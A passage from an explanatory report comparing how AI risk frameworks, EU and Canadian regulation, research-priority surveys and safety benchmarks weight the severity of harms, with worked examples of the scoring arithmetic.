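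Thomas and his co-authors also tried to measure the distortion with a "lie factor", originally devised for misleading charts, which compares the differences a chart shows with those in its data. None of the 30 papers contained enough numbers to calculate it. They also could not find a published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions. Several standards bodies recommend matrices despite this lack of evidence, although it does not prove that matrices make decisions worse.

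### Formulas in AI risk frameworks

Designers of AI risk frameworks have replaced or extended the simple product of severity and likelihood in several ways. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) lists three formulas that a panel of experts can choose from when assessing medical AI. Each formula gives a different answer for harms A and B.

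| Formula | Harm A | Harm B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of likelihood and severity | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie |
| Likelihood × severity | 10 | 12 | B |
| Likelihood × severity squared | 50 | 36 | A |

Brayé and colleagues explain the purpose of each formula. Squaring, for example, suits cases where the gravity of the outcome is the main concern. But they do not argue that any formula is correct, and they leave the choice to the panel. Their experiments use 810 artificial test cases, with randomly generated inputs, to compare how fast three computer programs find the risk levels a medical system should aim for under each formula. A program called Chuffed was the fastest, but the results give no evidence about which formula matches the harm that patients suffer.

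Whether the mean of likelihood and severity ranks risks correctly depends on what the inputs are. If the levels stand for equal tenfold steps, it ranks them correctly because it is half the sum. It fails badly if the inputs are a probability and a severity between 0 and 1. A harm of maximum severity that has almost no chance of happening then gets about 0.5, the same as a harm of half that severity that happens half the time.

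*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, defines severity in an unusual way, as duration plus speed of onset. Its hazard score, which runs from 1 to 64, is frequency × severity × (detectability + predictability). Frequency is scored from 1 to 4, and duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2. A permanent, instantaneous harm gets the maximum severity of 4, while a permanent harm that builds up gradually gets 2.5, the same as a transient harm that strikes instantly.

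This formula bases severity on how long a harm lasts and how quickly it happens, not on how many people suffer or how much they lose. The sudden, permanent deletion of one person's photographs would score 4, while slow, permanent damage to the health of a million people would score 2.5. Duration and speed matter because they affect how much harm occurs and whether anyone can stop it in time, but they are a strange substitute for the size of the harm.

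The document gives no reason for its values. A "high" probability counts four times as much as a "very low" one, when the real ratio could be in the thousands. Its worked example also gives disinformation a score of 49, but no combination of the listed values produces a score between 48 and 64. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a score offers little insight and that comparing scores across models and types of risk is far more valuable. But those comparisons depend on the same unexplained values. These problems have limited effect because NVIDIA decides who must approve a product mainly through a separate rating from 1 to 5, the highest of the product's ratings for intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

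*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), the most elaborate of these schemes, scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities. Likelihood is based on how often each type of failure appears in the AI Incident Database, so it partly measures press attention. Impact was "initially assumed as 4" out of 5, then adjusted using other sources. Oddly, one adjustment gives incidents that the MIT AI Incident Tracker marks as high severity an impact of 3, below the starting assumption. A later version of the impact scale puts both leaks of personal data and physical harm at level 5, without explaining why the two are equal.

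CORTEX then multiplies likelihood by impact, rescales the product to a number x between 0 and 1, and converts it with the formula 1 − e^(−3x). The curve flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues say that the conversion amplifies the most serious combinations. Raising the product from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041 to the result, compared with 0.451 for raising it from 0 to 5.

The converted figure makes up 35 per cent of the final score. The rest comes from five ratings of the system's setting, such as how much regulatory oversight it needs and how exposed it is to the public. For a general-purpose chatbot, these ratings are the same for every vulnerability and add 0.4375 to each score. Two vulnerabilities with a likelihood of 0 therefore still score 0.438, and the highest score, for discriminatory outcomes, is 0.770. The scheme's "critical" tier starts at 0.85, so no vulnerability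 of such a chatbot can reach it, however severe its consequences.

Muhammad and colleagues call their weights defaults that reflect a "balanced" profile, and leave alternatives to future work. They ran thousands of simulations with varying inputs but kept the weights fixed. The simulations therefore show how stable the scores are if the weights are right, but they don't test that assumption, which most needs justification.

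### Expert judgement as an equation: CVSS

Several of these schemes follow the example of computer security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Many security teams use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. Version 3.1 weights a high loss of confidentiality at 0.56 and a low one at 0.22, and uses the same two weights for corrupted data and for loss of service. A leak of medical records and an outage of the same grade therefore contribute equally to the base score. Organisations can take the extra step of adjusting the balance for their own systems.

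The values behind a score such as 7.5 are judgements that a committee of experts once made, although the score looks like a measurement. Muhammad and colleagues cite critics who doubt that CVSS is a proper index of severity, and others who find it poorly suited to AI systems whose behaviour changes over time. They nevertheless regard its structured sub-scores and weights as a valuable precedent, and they use CVSS categories to help set one of CORTEX's ratings. They apply the conversion loosely. In their chatbot example, they justify a rating of 0.60 by citing the CVSS category for flaws that attackers can reach over a network, but their own conversion table puts that category at 0.70 to 0.80.

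OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS, adding factors such as autonomy and access to tools. These factors cover some features that ordinary software lacks, but they do not justify the weights in the base score.

### Why people still recommend matrices

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review ten risk assessment techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, for use by companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They "strongly" recommend only three, including risk matrices, because matrices let companies compare and prioritise risks. They also warn against relying on any single technique, and say that all of these techniques together would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

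Companies need to compare unlike risks. A company that refuses to put a cyberattack and a discriminatory hiring tool on the same grid still has to divide its staff between them, and will probably do so less openly. According to JPT, supporters in the oil industry also say that a coloured grid is easy to understand and helps people communicate. Using a grid also requires a team to state severity and likelihood separately, which can reveal what its members disagree about.

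None of these benefits depends on multiplication. A panel could rank the 25 cells directly, asking for example whether a rare catastrophe should come before a likely harm of medium severity, and record its reasons. The problem of wide bands would remain, but the order of the cells would be a decision the panel could defend rather than a by-product of numbering the levels from 1 to 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends avoiding matrices altogether in favour of fully quantitative methods.

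### Levels tied to orders of magnitude

Full quantification is difficult for AI because many of the harms that worry people most have never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course based on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Engineers at a nuclear plant estimate the probability of each sequence of failures that could damage the reactor core. For AI, assessors would trace the paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society, break complex scenarios into parts, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. They would choose coarse bands for likelihood and severity, for example one for each order of magnitude, rather than precise probabilities.

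With bands like these, an assessor can add the severity and likelihood levels and know how far to trust the result, if every band on both axes spans a factor of ten. Two harms in the same cell can still differ in risk by a factor of almost 100. If their sums differ by one, the harm with the lower sum could still be the larger risk, by up to a factor of ten. If the sums differ by two or more, the harm with the higher sum is certain to be the larger risk, as long as the estimates put each harm in the right bands, whereas an ordinary matrix doesn't guarantee this.

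The method still needs a unit of severity. The MOD's example of a numerical band is 1 to 10 "Fatalities and Weighted Injuries", so somebody has already decided how many injuries count as one death. To put leaked records or lost jobs on the same scale, an assessor also has to decide how many of each count as one death, and a tenfold error in either number moves that harm by a whole level.

Most AI companies have not reached the point where multiplying severity by likelihood would be their main difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from established practice in other high-risk industries. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without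 any measurable condition, so an assessor cannot convert those words into powers of ten.

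## How do regulators sort uses of AI into risk tiers?

AI companies can leave "severe" undefined in a voluntary policy, but regulators need a rule for deciding which systems carry extra duties. The European Union relies mainly on a list of uses that its legislators consider dangerous. Canada's federal government scores systems with a questionnaire.

### The European list

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to high-risk status under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. It counts as high-risk if those laws require an outside body to check the product. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential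 services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within an area are high-risk. Under essential services, for example, Annex III lists systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for car insurance.

Under the EU AI Act, a program that sorts job applicants is high-risk because Annex III lists that use, and a tool that looks for tumours is usually high-risk because of how medical device law classifies it. A general chatbot that leaks a medical record is normally not high-risk by either route, although data protection law applies to the leak. The Act puts the hiring program and the tumour tool in the same tier, with broadly the same duties, and does not rank a wrongful rejection against a missed tumour.

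Some Annex III systems can escape the tier. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
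- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

Software that converts job applications to a common format could plausibly qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants could not. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as health or work performance. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether the exemption applies. The provider must document that decision, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the law as consolidated in July 2026.

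### Criteria without weights

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, through a "delegated act" that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. Article 7 sets two conditions. The new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, and its risk must be equivalent to or greater than that of the systems already listed. Article 7 then gives eleven criteria for judging the risk, which include:

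- the system's intended purpose
- how widely people use it or are likely to
- how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group
- how far the people affected depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out
- how much power the organisation using the system has over them
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome

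The remaining criteria cover the data, the system's autonomy, harm it has already caused, its benefits, and the protection that other EU laws provide.

Article 7 does not weight or rank these criteria. Suppose the Commission were considering two additions under essential services, pricing software for car insurance and software that screens tenants for private landlords. The insurance software would probably affect more people, but most drivers can switch insurer and the sums are modest. A family rejected by the tenant software may have nowhere else to go. The insurance software therefore ranks higher on extent of use, while the tenant software ranks higher on dependence and imbalance of power. Two officials who agreed on these facts could both cite Article 7 and still recommend different additions.

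The requirement of "equivalent" risk doesn't settle which uses qualify either, because the listed systems differ so much in risk. Many more uses would qualify if the benchmark were the least dangerous use in Annex III than if it were the most dangerous. Either way, the Commission has to compare harms of different kinds, such as a lost home and a wrongful arrest. A severity weight would make that comparison explicit.

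Under the reversibility criterion in Article 7(2)(i), an outcome that adversely affects health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, considers this too rigid. The rule also makes the criterion almost useless for ranking, since those are the harms the Act is concerned with. For example, a benefit that an agency wrongly stops and repays a week later counts as not easily reversible, just as a permanent injury does.

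The Commission's impact assessment for the original 2021 proposal describes how officials drew up the first list. They collected candidate uses from several sources, including a public consultation, and judged the severity and probability of harm using criteria much like those now in Article 7. For each use they selected, a table lists the potential harms, the criteria they considered especially relevant and the supporting evidence. Readers can dispute this reasoning, but the uses have no scores, so readers can't tell how close a rejected use came to being listed. Negotiators later changed the list, for example by adding an entry on life and health insurance.

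The Commission can remove a use from the list only if the system no longer poses a significant risk and the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Adding a new area requires ordinary legislation. If companion chatbots turned out to cause widespread psychological harm, the Commission could not list them by delegated act, however severe the harm, unless they fitted one of the eight existing areas.

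### Where the European rules stand in late 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that the core duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

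The Omnibus also moved some uses between categories. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces them. They prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, which puts these systems in the Act's top tier. By contrast, the Act no longer applies directly to products under the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, although the Commission can add safety requirements for high-risk AI under that regulation instead. The Commission may also limit the Act's application where other product laws contain similar requirements. The aim is to avoid duplicate duties, so the machinery change is little evidence of how dangerous legislators think factory robots are.

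The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The Commission says these examples are not exhaustive and may change. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's reading. The consultation ran until 23 July, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

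### Canada's points

Canada's rules are narrower and apply to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a permit. Each department has to complete a questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, explains that its 65 risk questions produce a "raw impact score" of up to 169 points.

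| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask what the department has done to reduce the risks, for example by consulting people or keeping an audit trail. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75 and Level IV from 76 up. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement.

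Despite its name, the raw impact score mixes severity with likelihood, and it also counts some things that are neither. Questions about data can contribute slightly more to the score than questions about the effects on people, and many of the data questions bear on how likely the system is to go wrong. One question is whether the project is in an area of intense public scrutiny, which affects the government's exposure to criticism more than the harm to anyone.

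Regulators give little weight to the number of people affected. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a question on the proportion of clients the system will cover but none on their number. A system covering all 300 clients of a small programme could therefore score higher than one covering a third of the 3 million clients of a large one.

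Because of the deduction, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. A department qualifies with 80 per cent of the 77 available points, which means it needs 62. A system with a raw score of 49, or 29 per cent of the maximum, is at Level II if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, its score falls to 41.65, just under 25 per cent of the maximum, and it drops to Level I. The deduction is also the same whichever risks the department has reduced, so good record-keeping can offset points for damage to people's health.

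The published ranges also leave small gaps. A score of 43 out of 169 is 25.4 per cent, which falls between Level I and Level II. Presumably the software rounds it, but the explanation of the scoring doesn't specify whether up or down.

### An employment insurance system near the line

Departments publish their completed questionnaires, and some show the points for every answer. One example is Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for its "Machine Learning Workload" project, which used an older version of the questionnaire (0.10.0). When new information arrives about an employment insurance claim, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such tasks arise each year. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the cases where nothing would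 change and send officers the rest.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would not be timely or efficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system partly automates the decision | 2 |
| Effects are reversible (1) and brief (1) | 2 |
| "Little to no impact" on each of five interests, such as health or rights | 5 |
| The system uses personal information | 4 |
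| That information affects decisions about the same people | 2 |
| Data come from several sources | 4 |
| The system connects to other IT systems | 4 |
| Four further answers about who holds and collects the data, and its security class | 4 |
| **Raw impact score** | **30** |

The system received no deduction for its mitigation score of 29 and was rated Level I. The previous edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 points. If that maximum also applies to version 0.10.0, the system scored 23.8 per cent, and two more points would have put it above 25 per cent.

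The department had already assessed a closely related model, which sorted a backlog of older claims. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that model, from version 0.9.1 of the assessment, show a raw score of only 27 but put it at Level II. Its score was lower than the later model's but its level was higher, because the level depends on a percentage of the maximum score, and the newer version of the assessment seems to have had a higher maximum. Whenever the government adds a question, every system that scores nothing on it moves down the percentage scale, even if the points for other answers stay the same.

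The two assessments also differ on public scrutiny. The department answered "yes" for the earlier model, which added 3 points, and "no" for the later one. The form had no question about why. If "yes" was still worth 3 points, that answer would have raised the later model's score to 33 out of 126, or 26.2 per cent, which is Level II. Under the requirements printed in the earlier assessment, Level II projects needed a review by at least one qualified outside source and a plain-language notice to the public, while Level I projects needed neither. An official's sense of how controversial employment insurance was may therefore have determined whether anyone outside the project had to check the model.

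The effects on claimants counted for much less. In the earlier assessment, the department's worst case was a claimant who was owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marked "no change". The department estimated the median loss at $300 and the average at $900. It rated the economic impact as "little to no impact", worth 1 point, though someone who has just lost a job might rate it higher.

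Harsher answers would not have changed the level much. The questions on reversibility, duration and the five interests each offer four answers, the mildest of which scores 1. If the worst scores 4, choosing it for all seven questions would have raised the later model's score by 21 points to 51, or 40 per cent of the maximum. A decision with permanent, irreversible and very high impacts on people's rights, dignity, health and finances would still have been at Level II, "moderate impact". Such a system would also gain points for high stakes and perhaps for vulnerable clients, but it would need at least 13 more to reach Level III. Because the scores are added together, mild answers about software can keep the level low even when the answers about people are severe. Saeri and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their experts to take the highest severity level among several harms.

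### Has the government explained the points?

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat states that it weights each question by the level of risk the question introduces or mitigates, and that it developed the questionnaire from best practices after consulting people inside and outside government. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), based on a conversation with two of the officials responsible, reports that they set a question's points by its significance relative to the other questions and adjusted the scoring as they added new ones. Using personal data, for instance, adds points.

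That describes a method of sorts, but it does not justify any particular number. In the employment insurance assessment, using several data sources added as many points as using any personal information. There may be a good reason, since combining records from different sources can introduce errors, but neither account includes one, or an explanation of why the two should count equally. Mantelero makes the same complaint about the previous version, in which fundamental rights could contribute at most 20 of the 126 points. He also objects that the government set the 80 per cent threshold and the 15 per cent deduction without evidence.

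The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 text drops the question "Are stakes of the decisions very high?" and adds one about the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. It also replaces a question about "particularly vulnerable" clients with one about whether the service has users from "equity denied groups". These changes look like improvements because the new questions are more specific, but they also alter what counts towards severity, and the document lists them without giving points or reasons.

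Departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question, which is hard to defend. If nobody has worked out whether a decision is reversible, the system is scored as though it is. A cautious regulator would use the highest score instead, or at least record the gap and calculate the level both ways.

### Comparing the list and the score

The employment insurance model would probably be high-risk in the EU. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The provider could argue that the model only does preparatory work, but would have difficulty showing that it has no material influence on the outcome, because it leads the department to close some cases without a recalculation. A claimant who is owed money in one of those cases may get it only if a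 spot check catches the error or the claimant asks. The same software would therefore be at the lowest of Canada's four levels and in the EU's high-risk tier, even though there is no disagreement about what it does.

The best argument for the European approach is that a company can read the list before it writes any code. A firm that plans to rank job applicants knows that it will face the high-risk duties, and it can't avoid them by giving itself favorable answers on a questionnaire. Elected legislators also approved the list, which matters if the choice between harms is a question of values. But the list doesn't account for differences within a category. A system that errs by a few dollars and one that cuts off a family's only income can fall under the same entry.

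Canada's approach can reflect such differences, and it has four levels instead of a single line between high-risk systems and the rest. Its main advantage is that outsiders can check it. Anyone can add up the 30 points, see that 18 of them concern data, and find out what happens if one answer changes. Nobody can do this for Annex III, because the judgement to list health insurance but not car insurance has no numbers attached. The reasons for Canada's points are missing, so its value judgements are still partly hidden, but a critic can at least identify the number to object to.

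The score is less predictable than its arithmetic makes it look, because departments answer the questions themselves. Kaye reports that they don't have to work with the Treasury Board team, although an official there thought assessments were more robust when they did. A department that wants a lower level has an incentive to choose the milder of two plausible answers. European providers have a similar incentive when they decide whether their own systems are exempt.

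### Borderline systems

South Korea has another way to deal with doubtful cases. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan screening. The list resembles the European one, but a company that has reviewed its system and is still unsure can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is high-impact. The company then gets an answer about its own product, which general guidelines cannot provide. The process also gives officials discretion, and other companies will learn little from each ruling unless officials publish their reasons.

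In the EU, a provider that relies on an exemption risks a national authority disagreeing later. The guidelines should make such disagreements less common for systems that resemble one of the examples. For other systems, the provider still has to judge whether a risk is "significant", and the Act gives no threshold like the numbers of deaths or dollars in the Californian and New York laws.

Canada has the simplest remedy, because its scores show which systems are close to a cut-off. The Treasury Board could require an independent check of the answers for any system within, say, five points of the next level. That check would have covered the employment insurance model, and a reviewer could have asked why one assessment recorded public scrutiny and the next did not.

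## How does severity enter research agendas and safety benchmarks?

Before regulators decide which AI systems carry extra duties, funders and researchers choose which harms to study. The tests they build affect which failures developers notice. Choosing harms and building tests both involve severity weights.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective Altruism Concepts' *three factor framework for focus area selection* describes a method that the careers charity 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems. The value of working on a problem is roughly the product of its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem, tractability is how solvable the problem is, and neglectedness is how little work it currently gets.

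Severity is part of a problem's importance. If a problem consists of many separate harms, its importance is the number of cases multiplied by the severity weight of one case. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the value of the next $1 million is the problem's importance, multiplied by the share of the problem that doubling spending would solve, divided by current spending in millions of dollars.

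| | Wrongful job rejections | Missed diagnoses, weight 50 | Missed diagnoses, weight 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 200,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Severity weight of one case | 1 | 50 | 500 |
| Importance | 200,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share solved by doubling spending | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Current spending | $10M | $20M | $20M |
| Value of the next $1M | 4,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

When a missed diagnosis has a weight of 50, wrongful rejections score twice as high on each of the three factors, and so eight times as high overall. Raising the weight to 500 multiplies the overall score for missed diagnoses by ten, which puts them ahead.

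A tenfold change in any other input would have the same effect, but the other inputs are easier to estimate than severity. Spending is on record, and researchers can at least try to count cases. Tractability is often a guess, but it has an upper limit, which is solving the whole problem. Two careful people could give a missed diagnosis severity weights that differ by a factor of ten, and no data would prove either of them wrong.

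Critics have paid more attention to another factor, neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight. An analyst can also drop it as a separate factor by defining tractability as what a fixed sum of money would achieve, since that already depends on how much others have spent.

### Surveys of research priorities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, took that approach for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of these researchers, 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew. They rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths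 or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
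| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools that track what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
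| 76 | Optimization and loss landscapes (the mathematics of training) | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Severity enters this ranking only as a threshold. An expert who thinks an area could prevent an accident that kills 200 people can choose "strongly agree", and so can one who thinks it could prevent human extinction. A leak of a whole country's medical records would not count if it killed nobody and cost $9 billion.

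The small number of raters is a bigger problem. The top-ranked area received three importance ratings, all 5s, and would have come sixth if one of the three experts had chosen "neutral" instead. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas with too few ratings out of the ranking, and they advise readers to treat the results as directional.

Multiplying averages of agree-or-disagree answers has the same flaw as multiplying levels in a risk matrix, but it has little effect on the ranking here. If the answers had been scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the top ten would be in the same order and access control would fall from 44th to 48th. Only two areas scored higher than access control on importance, and it ranks so low mainly because the experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues list it separately, with other areas that may need larger programmes.

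The experts disagreed widely about some areas. The 12 importance ratings for building AI with verifiable and robust designs had a variance of 2.63, where an even split between ratings of 1 and 5 would give about 4. The variance was only 0.38 for detecting hidden abilities in models, which had the most raters (16). The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether the experts favoured their own fields.

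*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, and published one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first for importance. A hub of security resources came first for cost-effectiveness but was not on the importance list. With two lists, a funder can see whether an item ranks high because a lot is at stake or because it is cheap, which a single score that multiplies the factors together would hide.

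Three of the people who ran the exercise had a financial interest in it because they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing. Specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose the interest, and the research organisation RAND asked its reviewers to check for bias.

Neither exercise measured how severe the harms would be. Saeri and colleagues measured severity but did not ask whether anything would reduce the risks, so a funder would have to combine answers from different panels.

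### Benchmarks that count every failure alike

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts with rules for judging an AI model's replies. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of replies that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

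AILuminate, a widely used pass-or-fail suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, has an official test of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). A model's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules, so each category has a weight of one-twelfth.

Suppose one model's only mistakes are helping with 120 of the 1,000 prompts about weapons such as nerve gas, and another's are giving financial or medical advice without a disclaimer 120 times. Both fail on 1 per cent of the 12,000 prompts, so they get the same score. The rules for specialised advice cover the disclaimer, not whether the advice is right. If MLCommons had ordered 3,000 weapons prompts instead of 1,000, that category's weight would have risen from 8 to 21 per cent, even if nobody had decided that weapons mattered more.

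MLCommons also grades each category separately, which would expose the first model's failures. But the overall grade is easier to quote. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under standard use. Ghosh and colleagues caution that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm, and mention a graded scale as a possible improvement. The grades MLCommons describes still depend on the number of violating replies.

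Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often real users make that kind of request, which would bring the score closer to actual exposure. But requests for help with nerve gas are presumably rare, so weighting by frequency alone would make them count for even less than they do now. The adjustment also needs a severity weight, and Yu and colleagues recommend measuring both frequency and severity.

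Some benchmarks grade severity but then discard most of that information. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling by chatbots, a language model rates the severity of each conversation from 1 to 5, but the main failure rate counts every rating of 2 or higher equally, as a failure. *MME-Safety* (2026) instead averages the severity scores, which a language model assigns from 0 to 10. Scores of 7 to 10 are for lethal or catastrophic consequences, so a catastrophe can count at most ten times as much as the mildest harm.

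The evidence on how well language models judge severity is mixed. *MHSafeEval* reports strong agreement between its judge and human annotators. But *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to rate medical answers, cites a study in which agreement between models on absolute scores was about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Clinicians as graders

In the most thorough example, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), doctors set the severity grades. The study includes 100 cases across ten specialties, based on written questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists about real patients, plus 1,000 variants with details changed. For the 100 cases, it lists 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

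Each action is rated from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, an 8 moderate harm and a 7 mild harm. A 1 means that carrying it out could cause severe harm, a 2 moderate harm and a 3 mild harm. A language model then checks which of the actions appear in an AI system's advice. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, and it does not have to judge how severe an error is.

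Advice from 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools had the potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors, and doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. AILuminate cannot detect harm from omissions, because a model that refused every request would break no rules and get a perfect score.

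To compare systems, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. A system that makes ten mild errors therefore does better than one that makes a single severe error, whereas a plain count would rank them the other way round. Wu and colleagues tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest at which small changes left the ranking of models almost the same, rather than getting the weights from the physicians. A stable ranking is useful, but it does not show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and weights that ignored mild errors might also produce one. The study does not report asking the physicians how many mild harms they would accept to avoid a severe one.

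The physicians also agreed less about severity than the reported "concordant" rate of 95.5 per cent suggests. That rate is for actions they judged appropriate or inappropriate, and it counts any three ratings within a three-point range as agreement. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore qualify, although they put the same omission in tiers with weights of 1, 8 and 24. The rate falls to 84 per cent if at least two ratings must be identical and the third no more than a point away.

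An error counts as severe only if all three raters call it severe. If one calls it moderate, its weight drops from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues chose this rule because severe ratings are noisy, but it probably produces lower rates of severe harm than a majority vote would.

The physicians had an easier task than most people who set severity weights, because they judged only medical harm to the patient. They did not have to compare a missed tumour with a leaked record or a lost job.

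### Weights in ratings of AI companies

Evaluators who rate AI companies also need weights, although theirs apply to safety practices rather than harms. Stelling and colleagues grouped their 65 criteria into four dimensions, each worth 25 per cent of a company's score. Within each dimension, they weighted the criteria by their own assessment of how much each one matters for managing risk.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
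|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
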